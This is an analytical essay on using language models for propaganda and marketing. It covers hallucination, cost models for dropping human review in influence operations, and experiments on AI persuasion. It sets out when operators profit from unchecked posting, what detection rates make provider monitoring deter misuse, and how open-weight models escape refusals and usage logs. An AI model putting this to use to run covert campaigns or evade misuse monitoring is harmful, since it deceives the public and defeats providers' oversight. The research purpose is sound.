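# Propaganda, marketing and other uses of language models that tolerate errors, and whether they are the first to run without human checks

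## Why some uses of language models can tolerate errors

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, some of it false. How much that matters depends on the use. A false dosage in medical advice can injure a patient, and a false citation in a court filing can get a lawyer fined. But a false claim in a propaganda post, a spam email or an article written to attract advertising revenue may do its publisher no harm. A use is error-tolerant if a flawed output does the publisher little harm, even if it harms other people.

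Soon after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, observers began to argue that language models are best suited to uses that tolerate errors, such as propaganda and marketing, and that publishers would drop human checks there first. A human check means that a person reads an output and approves, edits or rejects it before anyone publishes or sends it. The prediction was based on costs, and only evidence can show whether these uses were in fact the first to run without human checks.

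### How a model produces text, and why some of it is false

A language model predicts which word, or piece of a word, follows a given passage. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting billions of numerical parameters until it predicts well. The philosopher Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, gives the example of an unfinished sentence about knocking a pencil off something. The model might assign a probability of 50 percent to "desk", 10 percent to "table", 5 percent to "notebook" and almost nothing to "legislate". It then picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation.

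This procedure does not test whether the resulting sentence is true. The model still often produces true sentences because its training text contains so many of them. For example, the philosopher Fisher (2024) points out that the text names Paris as the capital of France far more often than Berlin. Errors are more likely when a fact is rare in the text. Researchers call a false statement that a model produces in fluent, confident text a "hallucination". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of why this happens.

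The argument compares writing a valid sentence with judging whether a given sentence is valid. Any model that can write sentences can also be used to judge them, by counting a sentence as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The share of errors in what a model writes is then roughly at least twice the share of sentences it misjudges, less two correction terms that are usually small. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn, so greater skill does not help it judge them. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected, after this first stage of training, to produce false dates for at least 20 percent of birthdays. The result holds even if the training text contains no mistakes.

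Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who tune a model for high scores end up with one that guesses. When Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

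*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) offers other explanations. It cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and it notes that developers train models on the judgments of human raters, who tend to prefer answers that agree with them. These explanations do not imply that any particular error rate is permanent. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors. It is hard to build a model that answers many questions and makes few errors.

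### Tasks that suit an unreliable model

In December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked on their blog, AI Snake Oil, what so unreliable a program was good for. They had tried some basic questions about information security, and most of the answers sounded plausible and were wrong. They advised against using the chatbot for education or health questions and doubted that it could replace web search. "For many applications, even a 10% failure rate is too high," they wrote. But they listed three kinds of task for which language models were already useful:

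- Tasks where the user can easily check the answer. Their example was debugging: once someone points out a bug, a programmer can usually confirm that it is there. They were more cautious about writing new code, and cited a study in which the coding assistant Copilot produced insecure code 40 percent of the time.
- Tasks where truth is irrelevant, such as writing fiction.
- Tasks for which the training text itself contains a source of truth. Translation was the example, since many web pages exist in more than one language.

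The first two uses on this list differ in how much they depend on human checks. Debugging can tolerate a model's errors because a person is there to discard them. Landes similarly advises people who want to learn from a chatbot to stick to things they can verify themselves. Fiction depends less on checks because factual errors, at least, can stay in the text.

Narayanan and Kapoor had legitimate uses in mind, and their list does not include propaganda or spam. For the publisher, though, these resemble fiction because the text serves its purpose whether or not it is true. Unlike people who open a novel, people who open a spam article usually don't know what it is. The blog post describes an early case in which people risked little by posting wrong answers, while experts and readers bore the consequences. Members of Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions, earn points for their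 answers, and the points bring privileges on the site. Within days of ChatGPT's release, members had used it to post thousands of incorrect answers. The answers had the right style, so experts had to vet them one by one before removing them, and within a week the company banned all generated answers.

The same post reported that spammers were already using GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, for search engine marketing, but it rejected the claim that misinformation would soon flood the web.

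### Indifference to truth

Narayanan and Kapoor opened their post with the philosophical term "bullshit". In *On bullshit*, first published in 1986, Frankfurt (1988) defines it by the speaker's indifference to how things really are. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of what he believes is true in order to steer people away from it, a bullshitter ignores the truth and says whatever suits his purpose. Some of what he says may well be true. Frankfurt objects to bullshit because it is phony, in the way that even a perfect copy can be a counterfeit.

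Frankfurt names advertising, public relations and politics as the fields with the clearest examples of bullshit. He does not think the work there is necessarily careless, since people use market research and opinion polling to get every word right. He suggests that people generally react more mildly to exposed bullshit than to exposed lies, which makes it less risky to produce. He also argues that people produce it whenever their opportunities or obligations to speak exceed what they know. A website that must publish hundreds of articles a day on every subject is always in that position.

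In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that "bullshit" describes a chatbot's false statements better than "hallucination" does, because the models are indifferent to the truth of everything they output, including the parts that are correct. They distinguished hard bullshit, whose producer intends to mislead the audience about his aims, from soft bullshit, which involves no such intention. They concluded that language models produce at least the soft kind.

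Language Log, a linguistics blog, discussed the article in a June 2024 post, *ChatGPT is bullshit*, and readers raised objections. Several replied that a program has no motives and so cannot resemble Frankfurt's bullshitter. One attributed the deception to the program's readers, who fool themselves about what it is doing. Another thought the large demand for bullshit answers mattered more than the supply, and said anyone who had reported upwards in middle management would recognise that demand.

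Fisher argues that a program without intentions may be no more of a speaker than wind in the trees that sounds like someone saying "shhh". Fisher therefore proposes a definition that does not require a mind: a model bullshits when it answers a factual question with a claim that nothing has checked for truth. Plain word prediction meets that definition, but developers can add checks. They can have the system compare each draft with reference texts before the user sees it, pass calculations to other software, or retrieve statements from outside sources. By Fisher's definition, a system that does this is not bullshitting, even if the check fails or the sources are poor.

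In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. Fisher knew of no such event, but ChatGPT produced a detailed story about a garden party in the summer of 1992. A month later, ChatGPT replied to the same question that there was no record of the incident. This looked like a new safeguard, but Fisher acknowledges in a footnote that other users were still getting false stories from similar questions.

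Fisher's reply seems right. If checks are optional, whoever runs the machine has to decide whether to pay for them, and a publisher who only wants clicks has little reason to.

### When a human check pays

The decision depends in part on how often models err, and they have become far more accurate since 2022. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. The top score on this stricter measure was 92.4 percent, which *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2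 Astra. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the error rate on plain text is probably lower.

Results on harder factual questions are similar. One test, AA-Omniscience, measures how often a model gives a false answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. In June 2026, *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) listed rates between 28 and 94 percent for five prominent models. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported 4.2 percent for Google's newest model, possibly on a different version of the test. At that rate, a model that answered half the questions correctly would give false answers to only about 2 percent of all questions.

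Whether a human check is worth its price at a given error rate is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let *e* be the chance that an output is flawed, and *c* the cost of an error to the publisher: what the publisher loses, in money, reputation, legal penalties or exposure, when a flawed output goes out. Let *r* be the cost of reviewing one output, and *d* the share of flaws that the reviewer catches. Without review, the publisher loses *e* × *c* per output on average. With review, the publisher pays *r* for every output, sound or flawed, and still loses (1 − *d*) × *e* × *c* through the flaws that slip past. If the reviewer simply drops the items he catches, review saves *d* × *e* × *c*, and it pays only when

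*d* × *e* × *c* > *r*, or equivalently *c* > *r* / (*d* × *e*).

The rule assumes that a dropped item costs almost nothing to replace, which is realistic for generated text, and that the reviewer rejects no sound items. It also leaves aside outputs that are merely ineffective, such as a dull slogan. The budget of a propaganda campaign depends more on how many outputs are usable at all.

Two examples with invented numbers show how much uses can differ. Suppose that reviewing a social media post costs $0.05 (ten seconds of reading at $18 an hour), that reviewing a court filing costs $100, and that the reviewer catches 90 percent of flaws in both cases.

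| Use | Cost of a review | Review pays if an error costs more than (*e* = 0.1) | The same with *e* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media post | $0.05 | about $0.56 | about $5.56 |
| Court filing | $100 | about $1,111 | about $11,111 |

Few errors in a single post cost its publisher even 56 cents. Errors in a court filing can easily cost more than $1,111. Voss mentions one order that fined lawyers over $110,000 for invented cases and quotations. The last column shows that a tenfold fall in the error rate raises both thresholds tenfold, so some uses that once justified a human check no longer do, even though each error costs as much as before. Reviewers may also get worse at catching the remaining errors, and if *d* halves, the thresholds double. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected in 2022 that mistakes were becoming harder to spot, even for experts, because models were getting better at sounding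 convincing.

The rule leaves out harm to readers, rivals and the public. Suppose an error in a post costs the publisher $0.10 and everyone else $5. Review costs five cents per post but saves the publisher less than one cent, while counting everyone's losses, it saves about 46 cents. A publisher who counts only his own losses will therefore skip a check worth nine times its price. Fines, lawsuits and platform bans can shift part of the harm onto the publisher and so raise *c*. The publisher's interests and the public's differ even more when the publisher is a scammer or propagandist, who may intend to harm the reader.

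A publisher may stop reading outputs even when errors are costly, because a machine check can replace the human one. A machine check is an automatic test, such as a proof checker for mathematics or a test suite for software, that catches errors without a person. If one catches 99 percent of the flaws before the reviewer sees anything, the threshold for the court filing rises from $1,111 to about $111,111. Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case of people relying on generated text that nobody has read line by line, in a field where errors matter a great deal.

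The rule's main simplification is that it treats every flaw as equally harmful. A fake local news site can publish at least three kinds of flaw, which harm its operator to very different degrees. A false fact, such as a wrong date, does almost no harm if readers rarely notice. An off-message article, such as one praising the politician the site exists to attack, is wasted and may do some damage. A flaw that reveals the author, such as a prompt leak, where instructions to the model are accidentally left in the published article, can expose the whole operation and lose it every site and account it has built. For an honest advertiser the order may be reversed, since a wrong price costs money and customers may not care that a machine wrote the copy.

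When posts can have several kinds of flaw, the publisher calculates *d* × *e* × *c* for each kind and compares the total with *r*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 percent of posts contain a false claim that costs the publisher one cent, 2 percent are off-message at 50 cents each, and one in a thousand exposes the operator at a cost of $500. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of each kind saves about a tenth of a cent per post on false claims, just under a cent on off-message posts and 45 cents on posts that expose the operator. If a review costs five cents, the savings from preventing exposure are enough to justify it, even though false claims cost the operation almost nothing.

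## What a propaganda campaign saves by dropping human review

An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to shift what a target audience believes or does. Many such operations need very large numbers of short posts, which gives their operators an obvious reason to try language models. But participants in a 2020 workshop on models like GPT-3 disagreed about whether this would save money, since some thought human labour might still be cheaper. Musser (2023), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tried to answer the question with a cost model in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. The paper mainly compares posts that people write with posts that a language model generates and people review. Adding one more term to the cost model gives the point at which an operator should stop reviewing.

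### The cost of a post

The comparison needs five quantities:

- *w*, the hourly wage;
- *L*, the number of posts a person writes in an hour;
- *α*, how many times faster a person can prompt the model and review an output than write a post from scratch;
- *p*, the usable-output rate, meaning the share of outputs that serve the campaign as they stand or after a light edit;
- *IC*, the running cost of generating one output.

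A hand-written post costs *w*/*L*. Reviewing one output costs *w*/(*αL*), and the reviewer has to go through 1/*p* outputs on average to find a usable one. The model is therefore cheaper than a human writer when

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*)/*p* < *w*/*L*.

If running costs are small next to wages, this reduces to *α* > 1/*p*. Someone who can review five outputs in the time it takes to write one post saves money if more than one output in five is usable. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which Musser co-wrote, included this simpler version earlier the same year.

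The wages and quotas come mostly from reporting on the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll farm" that ran fake social media accounts around the 2016 US election. BuzzFeed News' *Here Are Some Job Ads For The Russian Troll Factory* describes advertisements from 2014 and 2015 offering 40,000 rubles a month, or about $700. In 2022 Cyber Front Z, an apparently related outfit, offered an undercover reporter the equivalent of $1.41 to $2.78 an hour and expected 200 comments per shift. Musser chose $1.41 to $9.53 an hour for *w* and 5 to 25 posts an hour for *L*.

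Former employees' accounts fit these ranges. One, Burkhard, told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that the agency paid 45,000 rubles a month for 135 comments per 12-hour shift. Another told RFE/RL that the quota was about 120. At the exchange rate in the job ads, and assuming twenty shifts a month, Burkhard's comments cost about 29 cents each.

The review speed-up is much less certain. Musser had no timings of propagandists at work, so took a range of 2 to 10 times from studies of programmers using code-completion tools. The running cost, $0.0006 to $0.024 per post, came from the prices AI companies charged in 2023. Musser then drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges and calculated the result for each.

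On average, a hand-written post cost $0.44 and a generated one about $0.01 before any review. With review, the model broke even at a *p* of about 0.25 (95 percent of the draws fell between 0.12 and 0.51), with most of the spread due to uncertainty about *α*. A model with a *p* of 0.75 cut the cost of text by about two thirds, saving $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. A highly reliable model saved about 70 percent.

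The rumour that Chinese propagandists earned 50 cents per post does not support the $0.44 estimate, although Musser noted that the two figures are close. The 50 cents are in Chinese currency and worth about eight US cents. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) also found no evidence that the government paid by the post.

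Running costs have fallen since 2023, when OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens (pieces of words) from GPT-4, or about a quarter of a cent for a 40-token post. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of how hard generated misinformation is to verify, lists the model Sonnet 4.6 at $15 per million, or 0.06 cents for the same post, not counting the prompt. The cheapest models in that study produced a whole article for about 0.1 cents. A reasonable figure for *IC* today is therefore 0.1 cents per post, compared with Musser's average of about one cent. The lower figure changes the results only a little, because reviewers' wages were already the larger expense. With running costs near zero, Musser's ranges give an average break-even point of about 0.20 instead of 0.25.

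### How often the output is usable

By 2021 there was some evidence that models could meet that standard for short posts. That year, CSET's *Truth, Lies and Automation* reported tests of GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. The model excelled at writing varied short messages on a theme, such as climate change denial, with little human involvement. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, although CSET could not say how potential followers would respond. It also did reasonably well at rewriting news articles to give them a slant.

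GPT-3 did worse with longer texts. When CSET asked it for articles in the style of particular outlets, CSET's classifier matched the output to the New York Times only 52 percent of the time. The results improved greatly after researchers trained an older model, GPT-2, for the task. In an interview on CSET's website, co-author Drew Lohn said that GPT-3 also made factual errors on subjects its training text did not cover, such as COVID-19.

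CSET had people work with the model on the last two tasks, which were writing divisive messages for particular groups and changing people's views. A team could write credible targeted messages in minutes. In one survey, the share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people. Because people selected the messages, this result is only weak evidence of how unchecked output would perform. CSET concluded that GPT-3's weaknesses, such as wandering narratives and a tendency toward extreme views, matter less in disinformation than elsewhere. But its report also said that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA" (the Internet Research Agency), as quoted in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021).

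None of these tests measured *p* directly. The closest figure Musser cites comes from an experiment in which GPT-3 wrote 18 propaganda articles and only two missed the intended point, a success rate of 89 percent by a fairly low standard. Today's models write far better, but they may refuse. According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will produce content for information operations, many of the safer models score well by avoiding political content altogether. For a propagandist, *p* on those models could be close to zero.

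### Posting without review

For full automation, Musser assumes that every output is usable. The following extension, which is not in Musser's paper, drops that assumption. As before, *c* is the cost of an error to the publisher, but here it is averaged over all unusable outputs, including merely dull ones.

An operator who posts everything pays *IC* for each output, and *c* for each of the 1 − *p* that are bad. A usable post then costs (*IC* + (1 − *p*)*c*)/*p*. Setting this against the cost with review, the running cost cancels, and unchecked posting is cheaper when

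*c* < *w*/(*αL*(1 − *p*)).

This is the earlier review rule, assuming the reviewer catches every flaw. If a worker earns $4 an hour and writes 15 posts in that time, a post costs about $0.27 by hand. If reviewing is five times as fast as writing, the model costs one cent per output to run, and half its outputs are usable (*p* = 0.5), a usable post costs about $0.13 with review. Reviewing one output costs 5.3 cents, and half the outputs are bad, so skipping review saves money if a bad post costs the operator less than about 11 cents.

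| Usable-output rate (*p*) | Usable post with review | Usable post unchecked, before the cost of bad posts | Skipping review pays if a bad post costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $0.127 | $0.020 | $0.11 |
| 0.75 | $0.084 | $0.013 | $0.21 |
| 0.95 | $0.067 | $0.011 | $1.07 |
| 0.99 | $0.064 | $0.010 | $5.33 |

The limit rises tenfold between the first row and the third, so here too better models allow more uses to drop review. Goldstein and colleagues similarly wrote that more reliable models could let less skilled propagandists work with less human oversight. Cheaper models do not have this effect, because the operator pays the running cost either way. Dropping review also saves less as models improve. Before counting the cost of bad posts, the saving falls from about 11 cents per usable post at a *p* of 0.5 to under 6 cents at 0.95.

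A model can be too unreliable to be worth reviewing and still be worth running unchecked. If only one output in ten is usable, each usable post in this example costs 63 cents with review, more than twice the price of writing it by hand. Without review, it costs 10 cents plus the harm from nine bad posts, which is still cheaper than writing by hand if each bad post does less than about two cents of harm. Operators who do not care about bad posts could therefore have automated with much weaker models than anyone else.

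The extension somewhat overstates the case for skipping review. Musser's *p* includes outputs that need a light edit, which nobody makes without a reviewer. If 50 percent of outputs are usable after editing but only 40 percent without it, the limit in the first row drops from 11 cents to about 7. Musser's review time also includes writing the prompts, which someone still has to do unless software does that too, as it can in the agent-run campaigns of 2026.

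### Campaigns that can afford bad posts

In 2023 Musser thought that purely automated campaigns were unlikely in most cases, because most operators care about the consistency and quality of what they post. In a footnote, Musser made an exception for campaigns that aim to distract, for which "pure automation may be a perfectly workable strategy". Goldstein and colleagues similarly wrote that occasional incoherent tweets might be fine for Twitter bots that exist to cause chaos around a topic, as long as the errors do not make the bots easier to detect or trace.

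Musser's example of distraction was the Chinese government's fabricated social media comments. King and colleagues studied 43,757 of these posts from 2013 and 2014, found in leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi Province. About 80 percent were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to martyrs. In a random sample of 200, none argued with critics or taunted a foreign country, although journalists and academics had long believed that the people who write them, known as the "50 cent party", argue with the government's critics. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the office reported within hours that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year.

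A clumsy tribute to a martyr probably fills a page about as well as a good one, so *c* is low for most errors in a campaign like this, but not for all. A post that mentions the riot draws attention to what the campaign is trying to hide, and one that mocks the leadership could get an official into serious trouble. King and colleagues also looked for signs of bots and concluded that people, nearly all government employees, had written the posts, so the study is evidence about the campaign's aims rather than about automation.

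Russian propaganda offers a second reason to tolerate errors. Paul and Matthews (2016), in *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, described a high-volume approach that spreads messages quickly, through many channels and without regard for the truth. In a talk that year, summarised in RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), Paul added that it has no commitment to consistency either. After Malaysian flight MH17 was lost over Ukraine, propagandists put out many competing explanations to confuse people and to see which would catch on. A campaign like that loses little if two generated posts contradict each other. Its volume also burdens anyone trying to check the claims. *VEX-Bench* estimated that machine-checking an article generated by the cheapest models costs over 20 cents, more than a hundred times the cost of generating it.

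Paul argued that a high volume of messages helps to persuade people, but also that people are most persuaded by someone like themselves. A post that obviously came from a machine is therefore less persuasive, even in a campaign that ignores truth and consistency.

The Internet Research Agency appears to have tolerated incoherent comments but not ideological errors. Its commenters worked in teams of three and had to use five set keywords in every comment. According to Business Insider's *Russian internet trolls are trained to spread propaganda in three-person teams*, including all five mattered most, even if the comment made no sense. But Burkhard told RFE/RL that managers constantly checked the ideology of what staff wrote. The agency was already paying to review human writers for loyalty to the message, and Musser's figure for hand-written posts doesn't include that cost.

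Some operators had apparently stopped checking posts by the spring of 2023. Musser cites networks of Twitter accounts that tweeted ChatGPT's standard refusal message. A reviewer would presumably have stopped these tweets, which exposed the accounts. The operators seem either to have thought a bad post would do them little harm or not to have thought about it.

### Monitoring by AI companies

A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse and close the accounts of customers it catches. To estimate the value of this monitoring, Musser used the chance that the company detects the misuse on any one output and the cost of regaining access. Musser assumed that regaining access takes a worker between half an hour and two hours after each detection, at an average cost of $6.84.

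When detection rates are below about 0.1 percent per output, monitoring hardly affects the operator's costs. Between 0.1 and 1 percent, it starts to raise them noticeably. Somewhere between 1 and 10 percent, the penalties cancel the whole saving, and the operator does better to go back to human writers. For a model with a *p* of 0.75, the detection rate needed to deter the operator averaged about 4 percent. In a summary for CSET, Musser writes that a 10 percent rate would be extremely hard to achieve in practice.

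These figures assume that the operator's only alternative is to write by hand, but the operator could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. With the same example wages, a *p* of 0.75 for the hosted model and a penalty of $5 per detection, the company has to detect about 2.7 percent of outputs to drive the operator from the hosted model to human writers. If an open-weight model that works 90 percent as well is available, detecting about 0.14 percent is enough to drive the operator away, but the operator then switches to that model at an extra cost of less than one cent per post.

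Musser put the maximum cost of monitoring to an operator in this position at under $250,000 over a campaign of ten million posts. The paper's sensitivity analysis gives $740,000 for a similar pair of models, but its formula gives only about $100,000 for that pair, so the lower figure is safer.

Open-weight models have become more capable since then. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points to families such as Qwen, which range from models small enough for a home computer to very large ones. It notes that refusal rules, terms of service and usage logs do not carry over when someone runs a model locally. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that small local models can maintain a political persona very consistently, which helps a long campaign but may also make the persona easier to detect.

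Hosted models still suit small campaigns, because adapting an open-weight model has an upfront cost. Musser found that if this cost is $600 and the detection rate is 0.1 percent, a campaign recovers the money only after about 130,000 posts. Training a new model for $4.6 million would make sense only above roughly 410 million posts. The Chinese government produces about that many, but they come from many separate offices, none of which would recover the expense alone.

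### Accounts, distribution and organisation

Musser's model covers only the cost of producing text. A propagandist also needs accounts that look real and stay open, and Musser acknowledges that these may cost far more than the posts. He leaves account costs out because an established operation has already paid them.

Including distribution costs reduces the relative saving. If distribution adds a dollar to every post, saving 30 cents on text that cost 44 cents cuts the total by only about a fifth. Distribution also makes a bad post more expensive. An account can publish only so much before it looks like spam, so each bad post takes the place of a good one. The extended model adds the distribution cost per post to *c*. If that cost is 20 cents, the operator in the example should keep reviewing when *p* is 0.5, even if bad posts do no other damage, because the limit is 11 cents. When *p* is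 0.95, the operator can still stop reviewing.

A bad post can also get the account closed. Suppose an account costs $5 to replace. Ignoring other costs, unchecked posting at a *p* of 0.5 saves money only if fewer than about one in 47 bad posts leads to a closure. At a *p* of 0.95, it saves money as long as no more than about one in five does. CSET advised in 2021 that the best way to fight automated disinformation was to target fake accounts and other infrastructure, because the text itself blends in with human writing. Closing accounts also affects operators who run their own models, and it can make mistakes expensive enough that a campaign has to keep paying reviewers.

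Language models may make a campaign's accounts harder to find, however. Investigators have often exposed campaigns by spotting identical text across many accounts, and Goldstein and colleagues expected models to remove that clue by wording every post differently. They also expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists, including smaller ones. In an early case, a single researcher adapted a public model to the style of the forum 4chan and posted more than 30,000 generated messages there.

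Not every organisation will pursue these savings. Musser notes that Russian operations made little use of faked video for years after the technology existed, which suggests that ease of use matters more to propagandists than capability. The operators who posted ChatGPT's refusals used a monitored service, although by Musser's figures an adapted open-weight model would have been cheaper even for a fairly small campaign. A government department that gains status from its headcount may not want to replace its writers. Private firms that run influence campaigns for hire have stronger reasons to cut costs, and governments paid such firms at least $60 million between January 2019 and November 2020.

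## Experiments on whether persuasive text needs to be accurate

The argument that language models can produce propaganda without human checks assumes that a false claim in a post does the publisher almost no harm. That is true only if readers find false text about as persuasive as true text. Since 2021, researchers have tested this in survey experiments with more than 90,000 people. Most results suggest that persuasive text has to look informative but does not have to be true, although it is harder to argue for a false conclusion using only true facts.

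### What human editing added to GPT-3's propaganda

Musser's 89 percent success rate is based on 18 propaganda articles from *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024). The experiment began with six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each article, the team gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate, and collected three outputs.

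Researchers surveyed 8,221 US adults in December 2021. Each article argued for a thesis, such as that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Among people who read no article on a topic, 24.4 percent agreed with the thesis, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's version. Several of the theses were false or debatable, and only 38.7 percent of respondents found the real propaganda trustworthy. The study had no accurate articles for comparison, so it shows that dubious text can persuade but not whether accuracy makes text more persuasive.

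The study also directly measured the effect of a human check. A person read all 18 articles and removed the two that did not make the intended point, which raised agreement from 43.5 to 45.6 percent. Compared with reading nothing, the full set raised agreement by 19.1 points and the remaining 16 articles raised it by 21.2. By rough arithmetic, the two rejected articles persuaded almost nobody, but they did not lower agreement either. An operator with unlimited space and readers would therefore lose very little by publishing them, but if each reader sees only one article, the operator loses about a tenth of the effect.

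Whether that tenth justifies a check depends on how many people see the article. At the $4 an hour used earlier, a one-minute check costs about 7 cents. If 1,000 people see the article, checking it persuades about 21 more of them, at a third of a cent each. If ten people see it, each additional person persuaded costs about 30 cents.

Editing the prompt helped slightly more than checking the output. When the researchers cleaned up the example articles and stated the thesis plainly, agreement rose to 46.4 percent, even without selecting among the outputs. An editor can do this once per topic, however many articles the model writes. With edited prompts and only the best of the three outputs on each topic, agreement reached 52.7 percent, more than with the real propaganda. But Goldstein and colleagues chose the "best" outputs using the survey responses, which an editor would not have in advance,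 so this figure is closer to an upper limit than to what a typical human check would achieve.

### Conversations about political issues

By 2025 researchers could automate some of that selection. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn of a conversation, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method increased how far a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, shifted opinions, from about 6 points to about 9 on a 100-point scale. The small model was then at least as persuasive as the far larger GPT-4o (August 2024 version).

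This was part of a study in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. They rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Across conditions, the conversations shifted opinions by an average of 9.4 points.

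The most effective of eight persuasion strategies was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. A prompt to do this shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that asked the model to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and "deep canvassing", a technique based on sympathetic listening, did worse than the basic prompt. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation between conditions.

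To measure accuracy, the researchers had a model with web access score 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81 percent of claims scored above 50, which the study counts as accurate. But accuracy usually fell where persuasion rose:

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (points) |
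|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Automatic selection of replies (open-weight models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open-weight models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use fabricated information (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The prompt to use facts also reduced accuracy. With it, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. David Rand, a co-author, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. He said a model that has to supply a great many facts will "run out of good ones" and use worse ones.

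The last row of the table only weakly supports Rand's explanation, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 percentage points, too little to show much about the effect of lying. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that a larger number of inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive.

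They also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Such a system would shift opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate. The average across conditions was 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate. False claims per conversation would therefore rise from about one to between six and seven, while accurate ones would roughly triple.

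This is awkward for a publisher who wants to be both persuasive and accurate, because there are four times as many claims to check and more of them are wrong. A live conversation also leaves little time for human checks, since someone would have to approve every reply while the other person waits.

Most of the text that propagandists and advertisers publish is not conversational, however. In the same UK study, 200-word messages shifted opinions by about 7 points, and conversations with the same models were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive and tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one in their US studies. The UK study was far larger, so its estimate is probably better, but the benefit of conversation may vary with the issue and the audience.

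### Chatbots that campaigned for candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of facts more directly by removing them from chatbots' arguments. The chatbots argued for one of two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale.

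After the conversation, people who had talked to chatbots supporting rival candidates differed by 2.9 points in the US, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Each gap adds together movement toward both candidates, so each chatbot in Canada and Poland moved people by about 5 points. In the US, the share of people who said they would vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points.

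In Canada and Poland, some of the chatbots had instructions to avoid facts and evidence. With these chatbots, the gap shrank from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the chatbot campaigning for the Polish candidate Karol Nawrocki moved his own supporters 3.3 points toward his opponent. Removing personalization made no significant difference. The instruction also ruled out reasoned argument, so the experiment can't separate the effect of facts from that of reasoning. Still, it suggests that slogans and warm generalities are poor at changing minds. This weakness matters little in a campaign meant only to distract people, such as the Chinese cheerleading posts described earlier.

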